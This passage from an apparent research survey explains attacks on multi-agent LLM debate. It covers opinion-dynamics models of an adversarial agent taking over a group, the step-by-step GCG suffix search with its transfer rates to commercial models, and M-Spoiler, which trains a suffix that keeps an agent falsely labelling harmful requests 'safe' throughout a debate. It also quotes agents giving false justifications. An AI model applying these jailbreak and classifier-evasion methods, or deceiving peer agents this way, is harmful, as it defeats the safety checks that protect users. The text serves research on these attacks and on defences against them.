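With θ = 0.2 and equal attention to all peers, the equations predict an average opinion among honest agents of 0.8 with an adversary at the hub, 0.44 in a complete network and 0.28 with an adversary at the edge. Abedini and colleagues tested questions that all the honest agents got right with no attacker present, and measured attack success as the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. In the same order, the rates were 65%, 33% and 24%. The ranking matches the prediction, but the levels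 aren't comparable because the experiment measured the share of agents converted, while the equations give an average opinion.

### Takeover and protection

Abedini and colleagues derive from the equations that one stubborn agent is enough to take over a group of agents with no attachment to their initial opinions. If the honest agents are somewhat stubborn, the adversary must also be persuasive, meaning the others give it enough weight. In a complete network without the extra term for the previous opinion, the condition is w > ((N − 2)/N) × θ/(1 − θ), which approaches the threshold derived above as the group grows.

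The factor (N − 2)/N appears because the definition of takeover uses the average opinion of all members, including the adversary. This makes small groups look easier to capture than they are. For three agents with θ = 0.2, the condition is met at w = 0.09. Each honest agent's opinion is then only about 0.26, so both would vote for the right answer and outvote the adversary.

The same equations give three ways to protect a group: add honest agents, make them more stubborn, or reduce the weight they give to the adversary. Adding agents helps only if it lowers that weight. If the honest agents keep giving the adversary a fixed weight above θ/(1 − θ), it dominates a group of any size. In tests by Abedini and colleagues, larger groups were generally harder to mislead. They also built a defence that lowers the weight of unreliable agents.

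Making honest agents stubborn enough to rule out a takeover also rules out the corrections that make debate useful. An honest agent with θ = 0.5 never favours the adversary's answer if it started out certain of the right one. But if it started out certain of a wrong answer, it keeps at least half its probability on that answer, even when every peer is right.

### How much the good fit proves

Abedini and colleagues point out that their agents don't calculate averages. The researchers fitted the equations afterwards to numbers that came out of ordinary written discussion. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of how a language model arrives at its new opinion.

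The instructions may also have produced part of the fit, because an agent that follows them is averaging its opinion with its peers'. To vary stubbornness, the researchers told highly agreeable agents to move 70–80% of the way toward a peer that offered any reasoning. They told moderately agreeable agents to move 30–40% if a peer exposed a real gap in their argument, and the least agreeable to move at most 2–5%, and only if a peer proved them wrong.

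R² can also be high because opinions often change little between rounds, so any equation that keeps them near their last value will match them well. Abedini and colleagues note that opinions usually settle within ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round 7 might predict rounds 8 to 10 almost as well.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) avoided this problem by scoring only the changes from one round to the next. Three copies of a model ranked possible diagnoses for a list of symptoms and revised their rankings five times, each reading one neighbour. The Friedkin-Johnsen equations had an R² of 0.30–0.37 on the debates used for fitting, but only 0.04–0.12 on held-out debates. Some of the gap between these scores and the near-perfect fits in the other study is probably because these groups had no adversary, which left less systematic movement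 to explain. But those near-perfect fits clearly depend on the choice of measure and setting.

The equations have some independent support. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that groups of five identical agents mostly followed the Friedkin-Johnsen model, with Mistral Large fitting worst. The agents' average openness to others was above 80%, which corresponds to a stubbornness below 0.2. If stubbornness stayed that low under attack, an adversary in a complete network would need at most a quarter of the agents' attention.

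### Discrete answers

In the equations, a small shift in one agent's opinion immediately influences every agent that listens to it. But in many debates the agents announce only an answer and their reasoning, so an honest agent that gives the attacker's answer a probability of 0.4 still announces the right answer.

Suppose the honest agents respond only to announced answers. With θ = 0.2 and w = 0.25, their opinion rises to 0.2 in the first revision and stays there, because their honest peers all keep announcing the right answer. To change their answers, the adversary would need (1 − θ)w to exceed one half, which requires a weight above 0.625. Even with θ = 0, it would need a weight above 0.5. Real debates probably fall between the two cases, since an agent's reasoning can reveal its doubts.

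However, a conversion has a larger effect when answers are discrete. In a group of three where each agent weights all three members equally, the first conversion raises the weight behind the wrong answer from one third to two thirds. The adversary may make no visible progress for a while and then win quickly.

The debates of Amayuelas and colleagues show some signs of this. If the weights are constant, each revision should move opinions less than the one before. On TruthfulQA, growth in agreement with the adversary slowed in this way for Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5. But for GPT-3.5, agreement rose by 14.0 points in the first revision and 26.1 in the second, and for Yi 1.5 by 0.4 and then 19.0. Either discrete answers or a growing weight on the adversary could cause this acceleration.

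### Weights that depend on the argument

One of Abedini and colleagues' debates is hard to explain with equal or fixed weights. Six copies of Gemini 3 Flash had to choose a tool for sending a text message, and all five honest agents first chose the obvious option, "SMS_v2". The adversary, at the edge of a star network, argued that this name was a decoy and that the real messaging tool was "petFood". After one round the hub gave petFood a probability of 0.8, although four of the five agents it heard from disagreed. If the honest agents had started at about 0.1 for petFood, the hub must have given the adversary more than three quarters of the weight, when an equal share would be one fifth. The other honest agents switched to petFood in the next round.

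Attention to peers can also protect a group, which the equations don't allow for. With fixed weights, more agreeable agents should always be easier to capture. This table gives the attack success rate on the commonsense questions when the honest agents were highly or moderately agreeable, and in both cases not very persuasive. (The original caption labels the trait "stubbornness", but the attacker's own setting makes sense only if it means agreeableness.)

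| Model | Adversary at the hub: high → moderate agreeableness | Complete network: high → moderate agreeableness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% → 94% | 97% → 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91% → 75% | 41% → 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% → 31% | 5% → 13% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79% → 46% | 3% → 9% |

When the adversary was at the hub and the honest agents received messages only from it, agreeableness helped the attack on all four models. In the complete network, agreeableness seems to have hindered the attack on GPT-OSS and GPT-5 mini. Each honest agent there receives messages from four honest peers and one adversary, so an agreeable agent can side with the four. The difference was larger for GPT-5 mini on the tool questions, where the rate was 2% with highly agreeable agents and 28% with moderately agreeable ones.

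Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured the weights directly in eight small models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model saw a chat in which it had already stated a probability for some claim, then read a peer's probability and gave a new one. Dhayalkar divided the change in the model's opinion by the distance from its earlier opinion to the peer's. Under averaging, this ratio lies between 0 and 1. When the two opinions differed by at least 0.3, the ratio was negative in 5–24% of exchanges, depending on the model. In those exchanges the model moved away from its peer, which no set of positive weights can produce.

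Wording also changed the effective weights. Dhayalkar used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000 agents, keeping the network and starting opinions fixed. For Qwen2.5-3B, the final average opinion was 0.30 when agents phrased their messages assertively and 0.61 when they hedged. An attacker who chooses the wording can therefore change w, which the basic theory treats as given.

### Each model's own bias

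Language models also drift toward some answers for reasons unrelated to their peers or their initial opinions. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) notes that the Friedkin-Johnsen equations don't capture such biases. Those equations keep every opinion within the range of the group's initial opinions. But in 77% of Pokharel and Dantu's debates between copies of Llama-3.1-70B, an agent's probability for the right diagnosis rose more than 0.1 above the highest initial value. For Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, this happened in about a quarter of debates.

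In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) found that bias can enter even when a formula averages the opinions. They stored each agent's opinion as a number outside the language model. One model turned the number into a written comment, another read the comment and estimated the opinion behind it, and the formula updated the listeners' numbers. Groups of 20 agents discussed an invented policy, so the models would have no strong views about it.

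Agents with almost no stubbornness should have settled at their initial average of 0.50. They did with GPT-5.4, but the average settled at 0.44 with GPT-5.4 mini, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. Writing and reading the comments distorted the opinions slightly, and for the last two models most of these errors were in the same direction. If the errors lower the average by 0.02 each round, agents with no stubbornness (θ = 0) fall from 0.5 to 0.1 in twenty rounds, while at θ = 0.2 the weight on the initial opinion stops the decline at 0.42. When Akbar and colleagues included stubborn agents, the final opinions matched the Friedkin-Johnsen predictions, with an R² of 0.93–0.99. But a formula updated the opinions, so this match doesn't show whether language models average opinions by themselves.

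An adversary needs less influence than the equations suggest if it argues in the direction of such a bias, and more if it argues against it. In Dhayalkar's simulations, bias mattered more than agents that never yielded. Up to 10% of the agents always gave the claim under discussion a probability of 0.95. If the other agents had averaged their opinion with that of one random peer per round, 10% would have raised a population average of 0.5 by about 0.36 in thirty rounds. The actual effect was at most 0.15. The fixed agents mainly prevented agreement, and for Qwen2.5-3B the share of simulations that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%. However, these agents only repeated a number, while a real adversary can adapt its arguments.

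## How is an adversarial suffix found for a single model?

An adversarial suffix makes an agent give the wrong answer without any persuasion, whereas the adversaries in the opinion models have to argue for it. An attacker with the model's weights can search for a suffix automatically, and the standard method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG as a way to jailbreak models, which means making them comply with requests they were trained to refuse. Liu and colleagues use the same kind of search to make an agent call a harmful request safe.

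### The loss

The attacker first chooses a target, the words that the reply should begin with. For a jailbreak this is an agreeable opening that repeats the request, because a model that has written such an opening usually goes on to comply. For a verdict it can be the word "safe". The search then looks for the suffix s that minimises

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

Here x is the original prompt, y is the target, and p(y | x, s) is the probability that the model begins its reply with y. The loss is 0 if the model is certain to write the target, 2.3 if the probability is 10% and 4.6 if it is 1%.

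Tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't lower the loss by adjusting the suffix gradually. Trying every single-token replacement is too slow, because a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 give 640,000 options, each requiring its own run of the model.

### One step of the search

GCG uses the gradient to draw up a shortlist. Inside the model, a token can be written as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary item that is 1 for the token itself and 0 everywhere else. The mathematics also works for values between 0 and 1, so one can calculate how the loss would respond to a tiny increase in any entry. If g is this gradient at some position, replacing token a with token v should change the loss by about g(v) − g(a). A single backward pass through the model gives this estimate for all 640,000 replacements. Each step then goes as follows:

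1. At every position, shortlist the k tokens with the largest estimated decrease in loss.
2. Draw B candidates at random from the shortlists, each of which changes one token.
3. Run the model on every candidate and calculate its actual loss.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and repeat.

Zou and colleagues set k to 256 and B to 512 and ran 500 steps, so the search tests 256,000 candidates. Their algorithm replaces the current suffix with the best candidate even if that candidate has a higher loss, so the loss sometimes rises.

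The gradient only gives candidate replacements because it describes the effect of a tiny change, while replacing a token swaps one word for another. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the suffix is A B C and the target has a probability of 10%.

| Replacement | Loss estimated from the gradient | Actual loss | Probability of the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | – | 2.30 | 10% |
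| A → D | 1.50 | 2.53 | 8% |
| B → E | 1.80 | 1.61 | 20% |
| C → F | 1.90 | 2.04 | 13% |

The first replacement has the best estimate but raises the loss, so GCG keeps A E C. The effect of a token depends on its neighbours, so GCG recalculates the gradient at every step. In the next step, for example, changing A to D might lower the loss to 0.92 (40%), even though the same change raised it before.

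The gradient may not be necessary. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) attacked agents that use tools such as email, and replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random tokens. On the model Qwen3-4B, the random version succeeded in about 33% of trials and the gradient version in about 25%. At least on this task, GCG's success seems to come mostly from testing the candidates' actual loss. Searching all positions at once also matters. An older method, AutoPrompt, tests equally many candidates but picks one position in advance at each step. Its suffixes worked on 35% of new requests to Llama-2, compared with 84% for GCG.

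### Gibberish and readable text

The loss doesn't reward readable text, and the search changes one token at a time, which usually breaks a sentence. In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of text ending in "by inject", where almost the only readable next token is "ing". A search over the whole vocabulary will usually pick something else. Suffixes can still be meaningful, however. Zou and colleagues found one that contained a readable instruction to begin the reply as the target did, even though the search had started from arbitrary tokens.

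AutoDAN writes its suffix from left to right and scores each possible next token v by two things at once:

w · log p(y | x, s, v) + log p(v | x, s)

The first term is the attack, and the second is how likely the model itself would be to continue the text with v. The weight w sets the balance. AutoDAN also makes a shortlist with the gradient and then calculates exact scores, but it includes readability in the shortlist, since otherwise hardly any readable token would be left to score. Where many words would fit, they all have similar readability scores and the attack term decides. Where only one would fit, readability decides. The resulting text gets past filters that reject improbable strings. When Zhu and colleagues optimised on a single model, it also worked better on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than GCG's suffixes did. (A different method, also called AutoDAN, evolves readable prompts with a genetic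 algorithm.)

An attacker can also have a language model write the text. Hofer and colleagues tested Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one model writes many variants, another scores the target's responses, and the next round starts from the best variants. TAP doesn't need the target's weights, yet it succeeded in about 45% of trials on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24% for GCG. Most of its texts were written to look like urgent system messages.

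### Transfer to other models

A suffix transfers if it also works on a model that the search didn't use. An attacker who knows none of the agents depends on this, and so does any suffix that misleads several agents directly through a shared question. To encourage transfer, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests and as many as four models, all versions of Vicuna and Guanaco. These are the shares of 388 new requests with which the commercial models of 2023 complied:

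| Model | No suffix | Best short suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Zou and colleagues suspect that the suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's training data came from ChatGPT, which would make the two models similar. They also found that a long search can hurt transfer. In the second half of one run, the loss on the source models kept falling slowly while success on other models declined, a sign that the suffix was overfitting.

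Whether an attack works on another model seems to depend more on the model receiving it than on the model it came from. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) took attacks from each of five models of about 7 billion parameters and tested them on the others. Attacks from the other four models worked on Vicuna for 52–73% of requests and on Llama-2 for at most 1%. But a model that is easy to jailbreak isn't necessarily easy to mislead about a verdict, since Vicuna was among the hardest partners to sway in Liu and colleagues' harmfulness task.

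Reported success rates for GCG also vary widely between studies. For Llama-2-7B, *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published figures from 23.7% to 88%. The rates differ partly because the search is random and partly because success is defined differently. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) ran GCG for 200 steps on the same model. It succeeded on 76% of requests when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but on 0% according to two stricter judges. Under the more lenient definition, the model complied with 39% of requests even without a suffix.

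### Better positions and broader searches

Researchers have since questioned whether the end of the prompt is the best place for the tokens. For *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran a short search at every possible insertion point in 50 harmful prompts, and the end never gave the lowest loss. However, a prompt of 15 tokens has 16 insertion points, so even if all were equally good, the end would give the lowest loss only about three times in 50. They also found that the loss tended to be lower where the model's attention to the inserted tokens was higher. Choosing positions by attention raised success rates by 14% on average.

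The best position for the adversarial tokens varies with the model and task. Eddoubi and colleagues found that placing them before the request worked better than placing them after it on Qwen2.5 (60% versus 45%) but worse on Mistral (71% versus 94%). In Hofer and colleagues' office tasks, 30 tokens succeeded in about 3% of trials when placed after the attacker's request, 8% before it and 14% when split between the two positions.

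The search can also be broader. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced one search of 500 steps with ten searches of 30 steps, then continued the four most promising for another 50 steps each. The total was still 500 steps, but success on Llama-2 rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. Part of the gain comes from their rule for choosing suffixes, which favours those that also do well on the hardest requests. When they used this rule for only one of the two choices and the ordinary average loss for the other, success was 55.0% or 65.2%, depending on which.

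### How suffixes fare against newer models

Hofer and colleagues tested whether attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B also worked on larger and commercial models. Each attack put 15 optimised tokens on either side of a plainly worded request. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the requested action. The search for these tokens had used either a single task or a range of tasks.

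| Model | Optimised on one task | Optimised on many tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The attacks transferred within the Qwen family and mostly failed outside it. Even within the family, the optimised tokens may not explain all of the successes, because the plain request alone worked on Qwen3-4B in about 25% of trials with a messaging tool and 20% with a banking tool. It almost never worked in the other two settings.

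Jailbreaks may transfer between models better than attacks that require an action. Xiao and colleagues optimised suffixes on Llama-2 and tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini complied with 44.8% of harmful requests when the suffixes came from ordinary GCG and 56.7% when they came from the broader search. It only had to write a reply, while Hofer and colleagues' agents had to call the right tool with the right details. All these commercial models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates could differ for their successors.

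An attacker who has a model's weights may still find a suffix that works on it, even when suffixes from other models transfer poorly. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents repeatedly rewrote and tested suffix-search algorithms. Their best algorithms succeeded in every trial on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist injected instructions, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82%. The AI agents also targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which classifies messages as safe or unsafe, much as the agents of Liu and colleagues do. The *Claudini* agents developed their algorithms on a single harmful request, but on 40 others the best new algorithm made the model label 80% as safe, compared with 48% for the best earlier method.

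Size alone probably doesn't protect a model either. Cakar and colleagues tested a faster variant of GCG on Gemma 3, and its success rate fell from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. But they had limited computing power, and the result for the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign suggests that a stronger search could have succeeded. The agents in a group that are most exposed to suffixes are therefore those built on models with public weights, or on close relatives of those models.

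### One reply in one context

The GCG loss is computed on one reply to one prompt, which matches only the first round of a debate. In the second round, the target agent also reads its peers' replies, and the search never tested whether the target answer is still likely after those replies. Liu and colleagues show a debate in which one agent has such a suffix and its partner easily sways it.

The context of an agent that works alone also differs from run to run, because the model samples its tokens and the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results all become part of the context. *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this with a method called OPUR. At each step of the search, OPUR runs the agent up to three times with the current suffix. In each run, it looks for places where the agent was already fairly likely to produce the target,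 such as the name of a tool the attacker wants it to call, and inserts the target there. It keeps the most promising of these edited runs, averages the gradient over them and chooses the replacement in the suffix that gives the lowest average loss.

The table gives the success rates on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | GCG | OPUR, one run per step | OPUR, three runs per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests from the user | 37.5% | 56.8% | 75.0% |
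| Instructions hidden in outside content | 30% | 46% | 49% |
| Steering a shopping agent to a chosen product | 0% | 5.0% | 26.7% |

GCG and OPUR differ in their targets as well as in the number of contexts. GCG aims for a fixed opening, while OPUR aims for a target inside the agent's own reasoning. The last two columns are therefore a fairer test of the effect of adding contexts. Going from one run to three helped a lot in the first and third tests, but it also took more computation, and the shopping result rests on only about 60 trials. The gain in the second test was small and could be noise.

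Optimising a suffix over samples of an agent's own runs accounts for variation in what that agent writes. In a debate, other agents also write part of the context, and they argue against the target answer. M-Spoiler therefore simulates an opponent during the suffix search and combines the losses from several rounds of debate.

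## How is a suffix optimised to hold through a debate?

M-Spoiler uses GCG's search loop but computes the loss over a simulated debate, in which the target agent must repeat the attacker's answer after another agent contradicts it.

Liu and colleagues have their agents label harmful requests from AdvBench, a published collection, and the attacker wants the label "safe". The agents never carry out a request, so a successful attack produces a wrong label but no harmful content. The researchers warn, however, that others could use the same method for jailbreaks.

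Every reply starts with the verdict and continues with a reason of at most 15 words, so the target agent commits to a verdict before it has written any reason for it. The reason still matters because the agents read it in the next round. From the second round on, each agent is instructed to keep its conclusion if it thinks that conclusion is right, and otherwise to adjust it.

### The loss for the whole group

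An attacker with the weights of all M agents could calculate each agent's loss and look for the suffix s that minimises the sum:

L₁(s) + L₂(s) + … + L_M(s)

Lⱼ(s) is the GCG loss calculated on agent j. If the agents answer independently, the sum of their losses is −log of the probability that they all give the attacker's answer. For example, if that answer is "safe", two agents with losses of 0.5 and 1.0 give it with probabilities of 61% and 37%, and both give it in 22% of trials (e^−1.5). The sum suits a pair that has to agree, but it is stricter than necessary for a majority vote, because the attacker needs only most of the agents.

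But in the grey-box case, the attacker can calculate only one of the terms. Liu and colleagues call this a game with incomplete information. Dropping the unknown terms leaves ordinary GCG. To make the attack transfer, Zou and colleagues replaced the unknown models with other open ones and added up their losses. M-Spoiler uses the one known model and adds terms for later rounds of the debate.

Besides substituting for the missing terms, these later terms account for the debate. The ideal sum includes only each agent's reply to the original question, so it leaves out the debate even when the attacker knows every agent. A suffix could make both agents say "safe" at first and still fail if one of them changes its answer during the debate.

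### A copy of the target agent as the opponent

To simulate a debate, the attacker needs an opponent for the target agent. M-Spoiler uses a second copy of the same model, which Liu and colleagues call the stubborn agent. Its prompt tells it to insist that the request is harmful, firmly disagreeing if the target agent says "safe" and firmly agreeing if the target agent says "harmful". In the terms of the opinion models, the stubborn agent has a stubbornness of 1, and it defends the right answer.

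A copy is only a rough stand-in for the real partner, which may be a different model with different objections. However, an opponent that never concedes should be harder to withstand than most real partners, so a target agent that keeps answering "safe" against one will probably do the same against a partner that sometimes concedes.

A small model doesn't always follow its instructions, and some of its objections will be weak. The stubborn agent therefore writes several replies in each round, and a third copy of the model, the critical agent, passes the most stubborn one to the target agent. If the target agent has already said "harmful", the critical agent strengthens the stubborn agent's agreement instead. Amayuelas and colleagues used a similar selection to strengthen their adversary's arguments, but here it strengthens the opposition the suffix must overcome.

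### One iteration of the search

With two rounds of debate, one iteration goes as follows:

1. The target agent reads the request with the current suffix and gives its verdict and reason.
2. The stubborn agent reads this reply and writes several replies of its own.
3. The critical agent passes the most stubborn of them to the target agent.
4. The target agent answers again.
5. For each of the target agent's two turns, the software calculates the loss for the answer "safe" and the gradient of that loss with respect to the suffix.
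6. It combines the two gradients and uses them to draw candidate suffixes.
7. It runs a new simulated debate with every candidate and keeps the candidate with the lowest weighted loss.

The suffix affects the second-round loss in two ways. It is still in the target agent's context, where it can directly make "safe" more likely, and it has already changed the first reply and therefore the objection that followed. The gradient presumably captures only the direct effect, because it can't pass through the discrete tokens of the replies in between. Running new debates with the candidate suffixes captures both effects.

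The indirect effect could matter a lot. In their identity-theft example, Liu and colleagues compare two suffixes on the same request. With the single-model suffix, the target agent said the instructions were about preventing harassment, which is plainly false, and it switched to "harmful" after its partner objected. With the debate-trained suffix, the target agent said the request was meant humorously and repeated this after its partner objected. The partner then gave in and wrote that "reviewers agree" about the humour, although only one other reviewer had said so.

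The first-round loss depends on how likely the agent is to answer "safe", whatever reason it gives. But if the agent easily abandons that reason, the loss should be higher in the second round. M-Spoiler runs a debate for every candidate suffix, so it can favour suffixes that lead to more durable reasons, even though nobody specified the reasons. One example can't show how often this happens.

The extra debates add computation to each iteration. GCG can score a candidate with a single run of the model because the whole prompt and the target words are already available. M-Spoiler first has to generate the target agent's reply and the opponent's objections. If it tests as many candidates as Zou and colleagues did with GCG, a full search requires 256,000 simulated debates. The 15-word limit keeps the debates short, but M-Spoiler still uses more computation than GCG over the same number of iterations.

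### The weighted loss

M-Spoiler combines the losses from N rounds into a weighted average:

L = Σ f(k − 1)Lₖ / Σ f(k − 1), with f(λ) = α^λ

Both sums run from k = 1 to N, and Lₖ is the target agent's loss in round k. The constant α sets how fast the weights decline, and Liu and colleagues use 0.6. In a two-round debate, f(0) is 1 and f(1) is 0.6. Dividing both by their sum, 1.6, gives weights of 0.625 and 0.375.

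Suppose the search has to choose between two suffixes with these invented losses:

| Suffix | Loss in round 1 | Loss in round 2 | Weighted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 (82% "safe") | 2.0 (14% "safe") | 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 2.0 = 0.875 |
| B | 0.6 (55% "safe") | 0.8 (45% "safe") | 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.675 |

GCG optimises only for the first round and selects suffix A, while M-Spoiler selects B. With A, the target agent nearly always starts with the attacker's answer but usually drops it in the next round. With B, it gives that answer less often at first, but an objection has little effect on its answer. If the second-round figures apply after a first reply of "safe", the target agent says "safe" in both rounds in 11% of debates with A and 25% with B.

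The second-round loss rewards persistence because the software calculates it after the target agent has read a firm statement that the request is harmful and an instruction to reconsider. The loss is low only if "safe" remains likely at that point. A suffix whose effect disappears as soon as another agent disagrees gets a high second-round loss, however well it worked in the first round.

The general formula applies the same declining weights to the losses and the gradients, but by default Liu and colleagues average the gradients equally, so the declining weights affect only the choice among candidates. Suppose one token replacement is predicted to lower the first-round loss by 0.6 and raise the second-round loss by 0.1, while another is predicted to lower them by 0.1 and 0.6. Equal averaging ranks the second replacement higher (a decrease of 0.35 against 0.25), while weights of 0.625 and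 0.375 would rank the first one higher (0.34 against 0.29). In practice the difference may be small, because the gradients are used only to make a long shortlist of replacements.

With three rounds, the weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.18. The first round's share falls as the simulated debate gets longer, but never below 1 − α, or 0.4. Liu and colleagues found that the loss fell more slowly in three-round searches than in two-round ones. This is unsurprising, since a suffix that works in three contexts is harder to find than one that works in two.

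### Why the early rounds count for more

Liu and colleagues favour early rounds because they think the attack depends on "anchoring the agent's previous position". They argue that if the target agent doesn't say "safe" in the first round, the conversation is very unlikely to reach "safe" later. In the simulation this is almost true by design, because when the target agent says "harmful", the stubborn agent agrees, and the target agent starts the second round with two messages in favour of "harmful" and none against.

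Outside evidence for anchoring comes from Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, showed them advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy, and let them answer again. They left the model's first answer visible in some trials and replaced it with a placeholder in others. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the first answer was visible and the advice was neutral or agreed with it, the model never changed its answer.

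An agent in a debate can normally see its earlier replies, and honest agents tend to hold on to right answers. Once a suffix has made an agent first reply "safe", the same tendency should help the attacker by keeping the agent on that answer.

However, Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave opposing advice too much weight compared with supporting advice. They compared the models with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule. If such a reasoner is 80% confident in one of two answers and an adviser with 70% accuracy recommends the other, its confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%, so it should keep its answer. A model that gives the opposing advice too much weight may switch. A suffix that succeeds in the first round may therefore fail in the second, which is a good reason to include the second round in the loss. The experiment used factual questions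 and honest first answers, so it may not predict how a model behaves under an adversarial suffix.

Liu and colleagues also tested four values of α, with suffixes optimised on Qwen2 and two-round simulations. The table gives the targeted success rate, averaged over Qwen2's pairings with six partners.

| α | Weights of rounds 1 and 2 | Average success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.77 and 0.23 | 45.4% |
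| 0.45 | 0.69 and 0.31 | 46.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.625 and 0.375 | 49.3% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 48.0% |

They conclude that 0.6 is the best value and that this supports the emphasis on early rounds. But equal weights did only 1.3 points worse, which is probably noise. The same experiment included single-model suffixes, which α can't affect because their only reply always has a weight of 1. Their average still varied between 35.6% and 37.7%.

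The clearest pattern in the table is that too much emphasis on the first round seems to make the attack less successful. In the example above, M-Spoiler selects suffix B only if α is greater than one third, so at α = 0.3 it would select A, as GCG does. That value was also the least successful of the four, but α = 0.6 beat it by only 3.9 points, and the standard deviations across seeds were as high as 15 points for individual pairs.

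An early failure may not need an extra penalty. If the target agent answers "harmful" in the first round, its second-round loss rises too, because its own reply and the opponent's agreement are now in the context. The first round therefore affects both losses, even with equal weights. Equal weights also let the sum of the losses be read as −log of the probability that the agent gives the attacker's answer in every round, as long as the earlier replies in the context gave that answer.

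### Persistence without persuasion

The weighted loss includes only the target agent's replies. If the target agent outputs "safe" in both rounds and its partner outputs "harmful" in both, the loss can be as low as if the partner had switched to "safe", even though the attack has failed because the pair did not agree. In the opinion models' terms, M-Spoiler raises the target agent's stubbornness, but nothing in the loss raises the weight that other agents give to its messages.

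An agent that never changes its answer may bring its partner to agree if the partner readily changes its own. Otherwise the two agents may keep disagreeing, which would explain why the pair of Qwen2 and Llama2 so often failed to return "harmful" but didn't agree on "safe" either.

The target agent's replies needn't convince people. Liu and colleagues asked ten people to judge 48 adversarial replies from two tasks. The participants agreed with almost none of the replies that called harmful requests safe. They agreed with about 30% of the replies about whether two questions mean the same thing, where the right answer is often less obvious.

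Since the simulated opponent never concedes, the search also gets no information about which replies would persuade a real partner. The same problem affects the version for an attacker who knows both agents. There, Liu and colleagues put the real partner's model in the role of the stubborn agent, with the instruction to oppose "safe", rather than minimising the sum of the two agents' losses. The simulation then reproduces how the partner objects but not how readily it changes its answer, which may be why knowing both agents added so little. An attacker with both sets of weights could instead give the partner its normal instructions and include its replies in the loss.

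Ju and colleagues address this problem by training a separate model to predict how honest agents respond and rewarding their insider for shifting the predicted answers.

### The training set-up

Liu and colleagues usually choose Qwen2-7B as the target agent because it did better than models of similar size on most of their datasets. They use 48 requests from AdvBench and three random seeds. Each search starts from a suffix of 20 exclamation marks and runs for at most 500 iterations. The simulated debate has two rounds.

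The search can end early if the simulated debate reaches agreement on the attacker's answer, "safe". This can happen only if the stubborn agent disobeys its instructions not to agree with that answer. A suffix that ends the search this way has kept the target agent on "safe" and also brought the stubborn agent to agree. If the stubborn agent reads the suffix too, the suffix may have misled it directly. This would work on a real group only if the other agents also read the suffix and react to it in the same way.

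Most of the reported success rates are multiples of 1/144, which fits 48 requests with three seeds each. The researchers therefore probably tested the suffixes on the requests they had used in the search. The loss covers only one request at a time, which suggests that each request has its own suffix. Zou and colleagues, by contrast, optimised one suffix for many requests and tested it on new ones. An attacker who needs a new suffix for every request has to know the request in advance and have time for the search.

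The search and the test also used the same system prompts. This gives the attacker another advantage, because the suffix was optimised for the exact instructions the target agent receives. A real attacker might not know how the debate software words its requests to reconsider, and the results don't show how well a suffix would work if that wording changed.

M-Spoiler can use searches other than GCG, because its weighted loss can score their candidates too. Liu and colleagues also combined it with two versions of a faster gradient search and with the AutoDAN method that evolves readable prompts.

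### Other tasks and a problem with the labels

Liu and colleagues could apply the method to six other tasks because it needs only an answer the attacker wants and a stubborn agent that opposes that answer. In one task, the attacker tries to make the agents call a positive film review negative. For algebra questions with four options, the researchers renamed them "Moon", "Star", "Cloud" and "Sky" and made "Moon" the target. The stubborn agent in this task rejects "Moon" and otherwise tries to solve the problem, so it has no fixed answer.

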